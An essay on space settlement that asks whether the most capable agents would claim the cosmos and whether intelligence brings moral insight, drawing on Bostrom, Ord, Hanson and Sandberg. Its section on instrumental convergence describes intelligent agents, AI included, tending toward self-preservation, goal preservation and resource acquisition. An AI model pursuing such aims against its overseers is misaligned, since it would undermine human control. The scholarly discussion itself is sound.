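# Do the Most Capable Agents Win the Cosmos, and Does Intelligence Bring Moral Insight?

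## The two questions and how they connect

A small literature in futures studies, economics and moral philosophy deals with the settlement of space. Its contributors suppose that a civilisation that survives long enough could spread far beyond its home star, and they ask who would do the settling and what would happen to the matter and energy they reached. The settlers could include factions of one species, separate civilisations and artificial minds, so "agent" here means anything that pursues goals. One question is which agents end up with the most when many compete for the stars. Another, about ethics, is whether agents that reason better also understand better what is worth doing, and whether that understanding changes what they do.

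The two questions connect because hopeful answers to both add up to a hopeful forecast. An optimist might reason as follows.

1. The most capable agents will take most of the resources of space.
2. Capability includes good reasoning.
3. Good reasoners reach moral truth.
4. Agents who reach moral truth act on it.

If the answer to both questions is yes, most of the cosmos goes to agents who use it as they ought. Capability here means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Speaking of "moral truth" assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.

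The forecast depends on all four links, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who assigns each link an 80 per cent probability, given the ones before it, should assign the conclusion only about 41 per cent.

### How each link can fail

If only the first link fails, good reasoners still find the moral truth and live by it, but the galaxies go to whoever was richest, set out earliest, or had the fewest scruples to slow them down. The wise are then a minority with a few stars, and the outcome depends on what the winners want and whether the wise can persuade or pay them.

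Link 2 could fail even though agents must reason well about something to travel between galaxies, because that reasoning may not be the kind that moral insight requires. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He argues that an agent could have this skill to perfection and still lack another faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. If only this link fails, the winners are superb engineers who lack that faculty. Agents who have it may exist, and they would see what is right and do it, but they would not control the galaxies. Anyone who expected this outcome would want to cultivate moral reasoning early and for its own sake, since it would not develop as a by-product of technology.

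Good reasoners might fail to reach moral truth because there is none, or because reasoning has to start somewhere and bad starting points can survive any amount of it. If the other links hold, the winners would do what is right if they knew what it was. If a moral truth exists and they miss it, they use whole galaxies in ways they mistakenly believe are right. If none exists, they have nothing to be mistaken about, and the outcome is good or bad only relative to somebody's values, which the winners need not share.

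That leaves the case in which the winners know what they ought to do and do something else. David Hume thought that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom points out that even if moral beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire could override them. The future then depends on the winners' final values, the things they want for their own sake. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a capable agent need not be good. The thesis concerns which agents are possible and doesn't settle which are likely.

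The result could still be good even if a link fails. The winners might have had good values from the start and kept them, and then it would hardly matter whether reasoning would have led them to those values.

### The prize, and why it is finite

A technologically mature agent could use a star's matter and energy to build, compute or support lives. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how many stars anyone starting from Earth could ever reach. The number is finite because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating.

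Cosmologists handle this with a map that stretches along with space. Galaxies stay roughly where they are on the map, while a ray of light covers less of it each year. If the expansion rate settles at a constant H, a ray that leaves now has covered a map distance of (c/H)(1 − e^(−Ht)) after a time t, where c is the speed of light. The exponential term shrinks towards zero, so the ray never gets past c/H. Ord calculates from the measured history of expansion that light that set out at the Big Bang can cover 62.9 billion light years in total, measured at today's scale, and has already covered 46.4 billion. The remaining 16.5 billion light years are the radius of the reachable universe, which Ord calls the "affectable" universe.

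That radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those now visible, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. How much of this anyone could use is far less certain. Dark matter and thin gas between the galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter, and no one knows how to harness either. But a star could yield much more energy than it emits as light. Stars radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy.

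The number of galaxies within reach also shrinks by about three every year. In roughly 150 billion years, the only galaxies reachable from here will be the Local Group, the 55 or so that gravity holds together around our own. Ord doesn't think this is a reason to rush, because a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the total, and losing one per cent takes 50 million years. If agents hurry, it will be because they are competing with each other.

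All of this assumes that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. The conclusion would still hold for a somewhat different dark energy as long as the acceleration lasts, but if the acceleration stops, the limit disappears. Astronomers currently disagree about whether the density is constant. Results from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies, favour a changing dark energy once researchers combine them with supernova and background-radiation data. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* puts the signal at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue, below the 5 sigma physicists require to claim a discovery. The separate Dark Energy Survey found no such preference in six years of data. AstroArts' *ダークエネルギーサーベイで6年分のデータ解析完了* (2026) gives its combined estimate of the key parameter as −0.981, give or take about 0.02, where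 exactly −1 means constant density.

A November 2025 paper went further and suggested that the expansion is already slowing. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports that Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton and his colleagues have since rejected that result. But *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) still reports a remote possibility that the universe will one day collapse. DESI's full five-year analysis is due in 2027. For now, the prize is more likely to be finite than infinite, but this is not certain.

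### How a small start could reach everything

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a small part of one solar system would be enough to attempt an expansion on this scale. Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build, without forecasting when. They assumed that people can eventually copy anything found in nature and automate any task they can perform.

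The key device is a self-replicating probe, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, gathers energy and raw material, and builds more machines, including copies of itself. An acorn does something similar. It weighs about a gram and grows into a large, solar-powered tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a mass of 30 grams for the part of the probe that copies itself, including the artificial intelligence that runs it, with 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit.

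The energy comes from the Sun. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, dig up material, and put it into orbit as mirrors and collectors. These beam power back, which speeds up the digging. Growth is exponential, and on the paper's assumptions the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years. The swarm of collectors uses less than 0.1 per cent of the solar system's planetary mass. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes directly at their target galaxies, so the probes carry fuel only for braking.

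| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of one probe | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times allow for wasted energy and for spare probes. Two probes are sent to each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, where a speck of dust can destroy a probe. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and assume the probes coast, losing speed as space expands. On arrival, each probe repeats the process for the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations of machines reach nearly every star.

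These numbers are uncertain. With 500-tonne replicators, the fusion launches would need about 11,400 years of sunlight instead of six hours. *Eternity in Six Hours* names intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as its weakest assumptions, and ten times as much coarse dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group. Still, 11,400 years is very short on a cosmic scale, so the conclusion that matters for the competition holds. A faction with the output of one star could try to settle the whole reachable universe.

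### What decides a contest

"The most capable agents will win" treats several advantages as one, though an agent can have some without the others. Capability decides a chess game when the players have equal pieces and equal time. Resources decide an auction, where the richer bidder gets the house even if the poorer one is a better judge of houses. A head start decides who gets a seat on a crowded train without reservations. Final values can also decide a contest. If two equally gifted lawyers compete for a partnership that depends on hours worked, the one who wants to be home for supper with her children loses to the one who doesn't mind staying late.

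All four have counterparts in space. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that the richer of two otherwise equal groups can beat the poorer to every target if each can see what the other launches. Armstrong and Sandberg expect older civilisations to claim a far larger share than latecomers. An agent that insists on leaving some worlds untouched has less fuel for the next leg. Of these advantages, only capability is obviously tied to good reasoning, so the optimist's links 2 to 4 don't apply to a race that money, timing or indifference settles. Capable agents tend to gather resources over time, which helps the optimist, but only if the race lasts long enough for them to catch up.

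Agents with quite different values may still want the same stars. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant galaxies to compute better plans for the planet and to build stronger defences around it. He also concedes that rivals of similar power complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* challenges the thesis by using decision theory to see which choices an agent with randomly chosen desires would favour. The results support a bias towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom thought, and towards leaving less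 to chance, but Gallow does not find better than even odds for seeking resources or survival. Critics reply that the models contain no real equivalent of gathering means now for use later, which is what the thesis is about. If Bostrom is even roughly right, an agent's expansion through space is almost no evidence of whether its values are good.

A selection effect is a change in which agents or values are common because some spread or last better than others. It can happen without anyone intending it or changing their mind. Suppose two kinds of settler start out equal in number, but one founds 10 per cent more daughter colonies per generation. The ratio between them is 1.21 to 1 after two generations and about 117 to 1 after fifty. The strength of selection therefore depends heavily on the number of generations. In the economist Robin Hanson's model, settlers advance by many short hops, so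 selection has time to favour the fastest. It has fewer generations to act in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, where probes fly directly to distant galaxies. Selection can also work before anyone leaves. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that a civilisation stays at home only if every group able to leave prefers to stay or is stopped by the others, so a single sect of enthusiasts or fugitives is enough to start the expansion, and it will carry its own values.

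### Why longtermists care

Longtermists hold that how our actions affect the distant future is among the most important moral facts about them. Bostrom's argument from "astronomical waste" is one of their main reasons for taking an interest in space. Stars are burning unused, and their energy could support vast numbers of worthwhile lives, so every year before settlement begins forgoes an enormous amount of good. Bostrom concludes that preventing a catastrophe that would rule out settlement for ever matters more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas such a catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He estimates that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument depends on value adding up across lives and not fading much with distance in time. People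 who care only about those who will exist whatever we do have more reason to want speed.

Ord applies the same arithmetic to how good the settlement is as well as whether it happens. If waiting a year improved what a civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in five billion, the improvement would make up for the delay. By this reasoning, extinction is only one way to lose the value of settlement. Agents who settled everything within reach but made nothing of value would lose just as much, and agents who filled it with suffering would make it worse than if it had stayed empty.

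## A wave of settlers: Hanson's model of selection at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes how settlers could spread through the galaxy and get very little from it without anyone having planned this. At the time, most theories of what advanced civilisations would do came from astronomers and rested on hunches about society. Some astronomers thought that life fills every niche it can reach, and others that advanced civilisations outgrow the urge to expand. Hanson wanted a formal model in which many independent settlers choose how to travel, so that he could work out which choices would be common far from home after a very long time.

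### What the model assumes

Hanson pictures space as a desert with a few oases, which are stars or anything else rich in usable matter and energy. A colony at an oasis sends out seeds, and a seed is whatever it takes to start another colony. It lands, grows and launches seeds of its own. Four conditions do most of the work:

- Settlers' values differ from the start, or change as colonies found other colonies.
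- Colonies are independent enough to act on their own values.
- Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard against seeds that travel at a good fraction of the speed of light.
- The wave of settlement has run for long enough, without meeting another civilisation's wave, that the fastest ways of travelling have displaced all others at its edge.

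Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone, since after a long enough search there should be little left to discover. This matters for the optimist's first link, that the most capable agents take most of the resources, because settlers with identical technology can't win by having better machines. They differ in what they want, and therefore in how they use their machines.

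### The leading edge

Let x be the distance a seed travels from one oasis to the next, and T the time from one landing to the next. T consists of the years a colony spends growing before it launches, plus the flight. A line of colonies then advances at an average speed of x/T. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches. Seed mortality, A, is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip on average. Generational growth, G, is N/A, the average number of seeds that get through. At the very front every oasis is still free, so G is also the number of daughter colonies. Hanson's condition for the leading edge is:

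maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

A line of colonies with G below 1 dies out, so the constraint is easy to understand. It is less obvious that G at the front ends up at exactly 1. In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of them perish in every 10 light years. A new colony needs 50 years to set itself up before it could build one seed. Its capacity then doubles every 5 years for a century, and every 20 years after that, because the best material has run out.

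| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years from landing to landing | Speed of advance (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,000 | 100 light years | 300 | 33.3% |
| 150 | about 1 million | 200 light years | 550 | 36.4% |
| 250 | about 34 million | 250 light years | 750 | 33.3% |

The best time to launch is year 150, when growth slows. Before then, an extra year of growth adds enough range to make up for the delay, and afterwards it doesn't. Hanson proves more generally that if the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the leading edge never launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow.

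Now suppose that a colony launches its million seeds in year 150 but aims them at oases only 150 light years away. About 32 of them arrive. The colony's descendants multiply 32-fold in each generation, but they advance at only 33.3 per cent of the speed of light. After a million years they are some 30,000 light years behind a line that had one survivor per generation. A colony with survivors to spare could send its seeds a little further, or launch them a little sooner, and still not die out. Whichever colony does so becomes the new leading edge, and this continues until there are no survivors to spare. The enormous growth at each oasis goes into seeds, nearly all of which die on the way.

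The same arithmetic strongly favors tough seeds. With a constant risk b per light year, A equals e^(bx), so halving b replaces A with its square root. If a colony needs 10^12 plain seeds for one to survive, it needs only 10^6 seeds that run half the risk. Halving the risk again reduces the number to 10^3. A colony at the front would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each seed to get the first improvement, and up to a thousand times as many again to get the second.

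### What spreads at the frontier

The leading-edge condition contains nothing about whether the colonists are wise, kind or glad to be alive. In the invented example, a colony that spends half its wealth on concerts, parks and moral philosophy launches half as many seeds. It therefore has to shorten each hop by 10 light years, and its line advances about 1.4 per cent more slowly. After a million years, its descendants are about 5,000 light years behind, and none of the colonists at the front have inherited its spending priorities.

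Ten years later, Hanson described the lives that would result in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. Colonists at the edge spend almost nothing on luxuries. They grow as fast as they can, regardless of what happens to the oasis after their seeds leave, and their lives are about as hard as those of most wild animals or most people who have lived at subsistence level. Hanson thinks they could still find happiness and nobility in such lives. He says he is neither recommending this future nor warning against it. He adds that settlers with other values might be content to lose the race because winning would require them to sacrifice too much.

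Good reasoning does help at the frontier, as long as it is about the race. Hanson expects that settlers determined to win whatever the sacrifice would work out the best strategy in far more detail than he has. Patience can also spread, because he finds that colonists in a steady wave will wait indefinitely for the return on an investment, provided the return keeps up with the wave. Only uses of wealth that never add enough speed to make up for the resources they consume disappear. Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, replies that settlers could keep good values with little disadvantage by putting off most of their enjoyment.

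### Falling behind

Most settlers don't stay at the front. A late launch or an unlucky landing puts a colony slightly behind, where others have already taken the best oases and a seed's target may be occupied by the time it arrives. Colonists there stay longer at each oasis, accept poorer ones, and send out more seeds, at lower speeds. On average, each generation falls further behind the front.

Hanson thinks colonies that fall behind are unlikely to give up the race and build something lasting if the competition has been intense. A colony that fell behind through bad luck might catch up through good luck, so lines that gave up easily would have disappeared from near the front long before. Those that remain would trade a middling speed for a chance of a very high one. Even the people left at an oasis after its main launch want to leave as soon as they can.

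This is what Hanson means by burning the cosmic commons. Because the stars are unclaimed, no settler gains by sparing them. He compares the wave of settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly standing. The kindling represents whatever supports fast growth, while the trunks include resources that take too long to exploit, perhaps most of a star's light and mass.

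Hanson suggests that such a wave could have passed our region long ago. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars in which surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of each star's light. We would expect this result if settlers had rushed through, but also if nobody had ever come. The model also predicts signs astronomers could look for, such as wreckage, a shortage of the materials that allow fast growth, and a visible wall of activity at some distance. Until someone finds these, the quiet sky is only weak evidence for or against the model.

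If the first wave leaves usable resources behind, slower settlers could follow and use them. Hanson says that ignoring such later waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his 1998 paper. A second wave travelling from the same origin at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would reach about half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

### Settlers who stay put

Nearly all the settled volume eventually lies far behind the front, so what happens in this region matters more for the final outcome than life at the front. The 1998 paper leaves the region almost empty. In the later chapter, Hanson points out that a very small change fills it. If a launch leaves a little behind at an oasis, a few colonists can stay and develop it. Even if this happens only at rare oases, they can later send seeds to the abandoned ones nearby, and the region becomes "lively and full".

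Selection at the front disfavors leaving people behind, but only weakly. In the invented example, a line that always leaves a thousandth of its wealth for those who stay trails by about 7 light years after a million years, which is a small fraction of one hop.

Hanson also assumes defence dominance, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Travel uses so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more than the oasis is worth. The first people to stay can therefore keep the place indefinitely, so a region's long-term mix of values depends on which passing racers left people behind and what those people were like. Selection hardly affects such traits, so Hanson expects them to be somewhat arbitrary. Long-range weapons that required few resources would undermine this, because they might let an enemy destroy an oasis it could never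 capture.

So even if the frontier is grim, most of the cosmos could still go well or badly, more or less by accident. The race determines whose descendants can stay behind, but has much less influence on what they do there. They also inherit whatever resources the racers didn't burn, which could be most of what was there, and Sandberg doubts that expansion needs to waste much.

### The opposite argument: only the peaceful survive

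Several astronomers have used selection to reach a much happier conclusion, and Hanson quotes two versions of the argument and disagrees with both. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that violent and territorial civilisations don't last long once they have weapons that can destroy them. The survivors have learned to live with other groups, and practically every state and individual must have learned this, because a single exception could be fatal. They concluded that the only societies that last long enough to settle much of the galaxy are the ones least inclined to build an empire.

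Michael Papagiannis argued that selection acts against material growth rather than violence. In the 1984 passage that Hanson quotes, he says that the distance between stars forces every civilisation to face limits, that only those that give up material growth for non-material goals survive, and that the galaxy soon fills with stable and highly ethical civilisations. In *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations*, Papagiannis (1988) explains that nobody can realistically haul resources between stars, so a civilisation can last a million years or more only if its use of matter and energy hardly grows.

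Sagan and Newman, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), also argued that a society of immortals must strictly control its population, and that its members have more to lose on a dangerous voyage than by staying at home. If caution is heritable, the reckless die off and the society becomes deeply committed to staying as it is.

If any of this is right, the cosmos would turn out decent, as the optimist expects, but for a different reason. Good agents would gain power because bad ones had removed themselves, whether or not intelligence brings moral insight.

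The weapons argument is plausible for a species on one planet, but it weakens quickly once people live in several places. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, point out that people could resettle the Earth from a self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars, and that colonies at other stars would survive even a war across the whole solar system. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) makes a similar point about the theory that fast-growing civilisations exhaust their resources and collapse. That theory can explain an unsettled galaxy only if practically every civilisation collapses before founding its first interstellar colony.

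A more basic problem is that the weapons argument and Hanson's model are about different traits. Sagan and Newman's filter removes peoples that attack their neighbours. Hanson's leading-edge settlers take empty stars, hardly interact with one another, and seldom find conquest worthwhile. A people that had never fought a war could still strip every asteroid it reached, so the filter could work perfectly without removing the traits that Hanson's frontier favours.

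Papagiannis addresses the right trait, but his premise doesn't fully support his conclusion. Seeds don't need to bring anything home, because each colony lives off its own star, and a civilisation doesn't have to be crowded to send them. Wright and colleagues observe that colony ships could never carry enough people to relieve overcrowding, so those who launch them would have other motives. They calculate that if every colony launched one ship every 10,000 years, at about the speed of today's interplanetary probes, settlers would fill the galaxy in at most 100 million to 1 billion years, even with no population growth on mature colonies. Newman and Sagan had earlier estimated about 10 billion years for zero growth, but their model treated the stars as fixed. Real stars drift past one another, which keeps bringing new targets within range.

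Wright and colleagues also coined the term "monocultural fallacy" for assuming that a habit one culture might well have will be shared by every culture of every species for all time. Most fifteenth-century Europeans had no wish to cross the Atlantic, but a few people crossed it anyway. The argument about immortals has this weakness, since it may describe the people who stay at home quite well but doesn't account for those who leave and settle the frontier.

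Hanson's side shouldn't rely too heavily on human history either. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* treats the spread of Western civilisation at the expense of the Kung San of southern Africa as a hint that fast expanders win. But the colonisers had better weapons, while Hanson's model gives all settlers the same technology. Hanson himself notes that people well behind the frontier have recently competed very well with people on it because of economies of scale, which he assumes won't exist between oases.

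### How many generations, and how faithful the copies?

Hanson says that an evolutionary analysis needs enough generations, enough variety of personality, and enough stability of personality from one generation to the next. The rival arguments also need some of these, though in different amounts.

In the invented example a generation takes 550 years, so a million years contain about 1,800 generations. Suppose Sagan and Newman's filter works so well that only one departing colony in a million is hasty, and that hasty colonies found 10 per cent more daughter colonies than the rest. If daughters resemble their parents, hasty colonies outnumber the others after about 145 generations, or 80,000 years, before the wave has crossed a third of the galaxy. The filter acts only once on each civilisation, before it spreads, so it can select among existing civilisations but can't build up a trait step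 by step as repeated settlement can.

Hanson's model depends on settlers travelling in short hops, and his later chapter assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in a single voyage. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, frontier selection has time to work within a galaxy but almost none between galaxies, and the first launchers spread their values, whatever they are, to most of the reachable universe.

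How much luxury selection removes from the frontier depends on how faithfully colonies copy their values. If a thrifty line of colonies competes with one that diverts half its wealth to other things and always copies itself faithfully, the thrifty line has twice the seeds. It therefore keeps its lead even if almost half of its surviving daughter colonies abandon thrift in every generation. Against a rival that diverts only a thousandth, it loses the lead if more than one daughter in a thousand lapses. Large luxuries should therefore disappear from the frontier even when values drift a good deal from parent to child, but small ones only if copying is nearly perfect. This is another reason to take Hanson's stay-put settlers seriously.

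Selection would stop if all the colonists set out with the same values and copied them perfectly. Hanson imagines a strong government that holds all colonists to one standard personality for a million years, with each colonist working to prevent deviation in neighbours and descendants. If that personality wanted slow settlement, settlement would be slow. Sagan and Newman need something close to this, since the peaceful disposition they assume has to survive in practically every individual at every colony. Hanson needs only one or two colonists who want to win and enough generations of competition. This difference favours his argument over theirs once settlement has begun, though not before.

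It doesn't make his scenario likely. In 2008 he gave it at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which he co-wrote, allows that perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilisations ever start a fast, sustained expansion. The outcome also depends on neighbours. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), a civilisation is sure to end up with more space than another if its probes are faster and it takes less time to fill the space they reach. If each has one of these advantages, which one has more space can change over time. Delays in filling space are more damaging when the universe is crowded.

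*Against the Empire* (2008) calls the burning of the commons almost a *reductio ad absurdum* of expansionism. We can see it coming this early in our history, so we ought to avoid it. But one settler's foresight doesn't slow the others, and a colony that holds back alone drops out of the front. Avoiding the outcome takes coordination, which Hanson thinks is possible only for a limited time. While the economy near home is still growing fast, later and richer expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows and enough varied settlers are far enough away, threats and rewards from the centre can't reach them in time to matter.

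## Two groups race from one star: Sandberg's model

When probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, selection has little time to work, and what each side has at the start matters more. Sandberg considers two groups of one species that leave the same star at the same moment, each trying to claim as much as possible. Both have reached technological maturity, so neither has better machines. They can convert matter into energy without loss, aim accurately at remote targets, and build probes that copy themselves on arrival. Whichever group reaches a target first claims it, and the other cannot take it.

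### Turning matter into speed

Suppose a group starts with matter of total mass R. It makes a fraction f of this into probes of mass m, which gives it N = fR/m probes, and converts the rest into energy to launch them. Physicists describe very high speeds with the Lorentz factor γ (gamma), which is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed v approaches the speed of light c:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

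Accelerating a mass m to speed v takes an energy of (γ − 1)mc². The probes have a combined mass of fR, so launching them all takes (γ − 1)fRc². The remaining matter supplies (1 − f)Rc². If the group uses all of it, the two amounts are equal, so γ − 1 = (1 − f)/f, and therefore:

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²)

With f = 0.5, γ is 2 and the probes fly at about 86.6 per cent of the speed of light (√0.75 c). The table compares this with other choices for a group that could launch 1,000 probes at f = 0.5.

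| Share of matter made into probes (f) | γ | Speed (share of light speed) | Probes launched | Years to cover 100 light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 43.6% | 1,800 | 229 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 86.6% | 1,000 | 115 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 96.8% | 500 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.5% | 200 | 100.5 |

Lowering f from 0.25 to 0.1 cuts the group's probes from 500 to 200 and saves less than three years over 100 light years. Faster probes also need more fuel to brake. Even with a perfect rocket, one that turns all its fuel into light, a probe must start with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to brake from γ = 2, and about 20 times to brake from γ = 10.

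### Why the richer group can take everything

Since fR is the same as Nm, the speed formula can be written as γ = R/(Nm). If two groups send equal probes to the same targets, the probes' γ factors are proportional to the groups' resources. If the richer group has twice the resources and the poorer group's probes fly at γ = 2, the richer group's fly at γ = 4 and reach a target 100 light years away 12 years earlier. They also reach every other target first, so the poorer group gets nothing. An advantage of just 1 per cent would have the same effect, although the richer group's probes would reach the target at 100 light years only about four and a half months earlier.

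The poorer group could give up some targets and fly faster to the rest. If it aims at only a quarter of the targets, its γ rises to 8, twice the richer group's. But if the richer group sees this in time, it can send slightly faster probes to the same targets. Each probe uses γm of matter, including its launch energy, so this takes slightly more than the poorer group's whole stock. The richer group still has almost half of its own stock left for the other targets, where it has no competition. If its advantage were smaller, it might have to leave some targets unclaimed for a while, as Sandberg notes, but the poorer group would have nothing left to claim them with.

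The group with more resources shuts the other out only when each side can watch the other. If the richer group can't see its rival's launches and spreads its probes evenly at γ = 4, the poorer group, with a third of the combined resources, can pick just under half of the targets and win them by sending its probes at slightly more than γ = 4. A richer group that suspected this would vary its speeds unpredictably, and the poorer group would have to choose its targets at random for the same reason.

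### Where extra resources stop helping

At these speeds, a collision with a grain of dust can destroy a probe. Sandberg estimates the highest safe speed by requiring that the energy of a collision stay below the energy that holds the probe together, which is about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. In his formula, the highest safe value of γ − 1, where γ is the Lorentz factor, is proportional to the probe's mass. If the worst grain on the route weighs 2.5 micrograms, which he considers a plausible common hazard, the highest safe speed is 13 per cent of light speed for a 30-gram probe and 91 per cent for a 5-kilogram probe. A rich group can therefore get past the dust limit for a while by building heavier probes.

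Gas also limits a probe's speed, because the thin hydrogen between the stars hits a fast probe as a beam of high-energy protons. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12. A metre-long rod flying end-on, with a front of one square centimetre, could go up to γ = 96, but every design falls apart at some speed.

Once both groups' probes fly at that speed, extra resources only let a group send more probes. If many probes fail on the way, each additional one gives a group another chance of success, and its overall chances depend on how its resources compare with its rival's. The richer group can take the safest targets and leave the poorer one to gamble on the rest. Still, a poorer group that would have won nothing at lower speeds can now expect to win something.

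This lottery is one of the few situations in which Sandberg thinks it rational to use up resources on the scale that Hanson fears, because there is no limit to how much matter a group can turn into extra lottery tickets. Speed alone wouldn't justify using so much. To raise γ from 2 to 100 million, a group would need the matter from a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for γ = 2, because volume grows with the cube of distance. That region is tiny compared with the space the group could then reach.

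### When to launch

A group whose technology is still improving has to decide whether to wait for better engines. A ship that leaves now at speed v1 covers a distance L in a time L/v1. A ship that leaves after a delay d at a higher speed v2 arrives after d + L/v2. So waiting pays if:

L(1/v1 − 1/v2) > d

Over 100 light years, an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent of light speed makes up for a delay of up to 33 years. Over a billion light years, a group whose ships can already travel close to light speed should wait a year for an improvement of one part in a billion. Sandberg infers that rational rivals might all wait until their species reaches technological maturity, and then the richer group wins as before. The poorer group can foresee this, so it may want to launch early and in secret. This works best over short distances. Over 10 light years, the improvement from 50 to 60 per cent makes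 up for a delay of only about three years, so a richer group that waits longer than that arrives second.

A group can also use the matter of nearby stars to power faster probes, which helps it win distant stars. In Sandberg's example, two groups want to reach a destination 200 light years away. Group 1 has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources, launches immediately at 83 per cent of light speed, and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 has the remaining 20 per cent, so its probes could travel at only 55 per cent of light speed and would need 361 years.

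Group 2 therefore spreads to nearby stars first. In the model, it gains 0.004 solar systems' worth of usable resources for every cubic light year it settles, and the settled volume grows with the cube of time. After 12 or 13 years, its territory extends about 7 light years in every direction and contains roughly five solar systems' worth of resources. It uses all of them for a dash at almost 99 per cent of light speed and arrives 214 years after the start, 26 years before Group 1. Group 2 would lose if it gathered resources for less than 7 years, because it would still be too slow, or for more than 40, because Group 1 would be too far ahead to catch.

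Group 2 wins only because Group 1 makes a serious mistake. Group 1 had faster probes, so it could have claimed those nearby stars first and then launched for the distant one with more resources than Group 2 gathered. If both groups play well, the richer one wins again.

The example also favors Group 2 by assuming it can use new resources as soon as it claims them. Sandberg mentions an earlier estimate that it would take about 40 years to start using them. With that delay, Group 2 would arrive after 254 years and lose. The delay hardly matters in longer races. Over two million light years, Group 1's probes would need about 2.4 million years, and a group that gathered resources for a few centuries could beat them by nearly 400,000 years.

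### What capability still does

None of these results implies that greater capability alone wins the race. At technological maturity both sides have the same engines, and if they also have equal resources and start together, one can beat the other only by luck or by making fewer mistakes. Bad planning can greatly reduce the volume of space a group reaches. Probes launched once at half the speed of light can cover about 4 billion light years before the expansion of space stops their progress. Sandberg reports that they get 86 per cent further if they stop every billion years to accelerate again with local resources, which gives them more than six times the volume. But a mature civilisation should be able to work this out, so an advantage in planning might not last.

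Capability probably matters most before the race. The more capable group may reach maturity first, launch first, and gather more resources in the meantime. *how to make the future better* describes how this could happen inside the solar system, where nobody yet owns most of the matter and energy. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim enough of it to outgrow everyone else without using force. The energy available is about a billion times what the Earth receives from the Sun, so the lead would last even after rivals caught up technologically. Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* discuss whether someone gains a decisive lead on Earth, in the solar system, or only in the race for the stars. One thinks whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors has a high chance of gaining a decisive lead, if advanced AI hasn't already decided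 who gets it.

A head start can also become permanent. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a group that leaves early enough can settle galaxies that later groups can never reach, and it may do so even with slower probes.

So the optimist's first link, that the most capable agents take most of the resources, could hold in Sandberg's race, but only indirectly, if capable groups had already become the rich ones. A group could just as well be rich because it inherited a large country, was in the right place at the right time, or was willing to take what others left alone, and it would have the same speed under the formulas.

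### Can the winner keep its stars?

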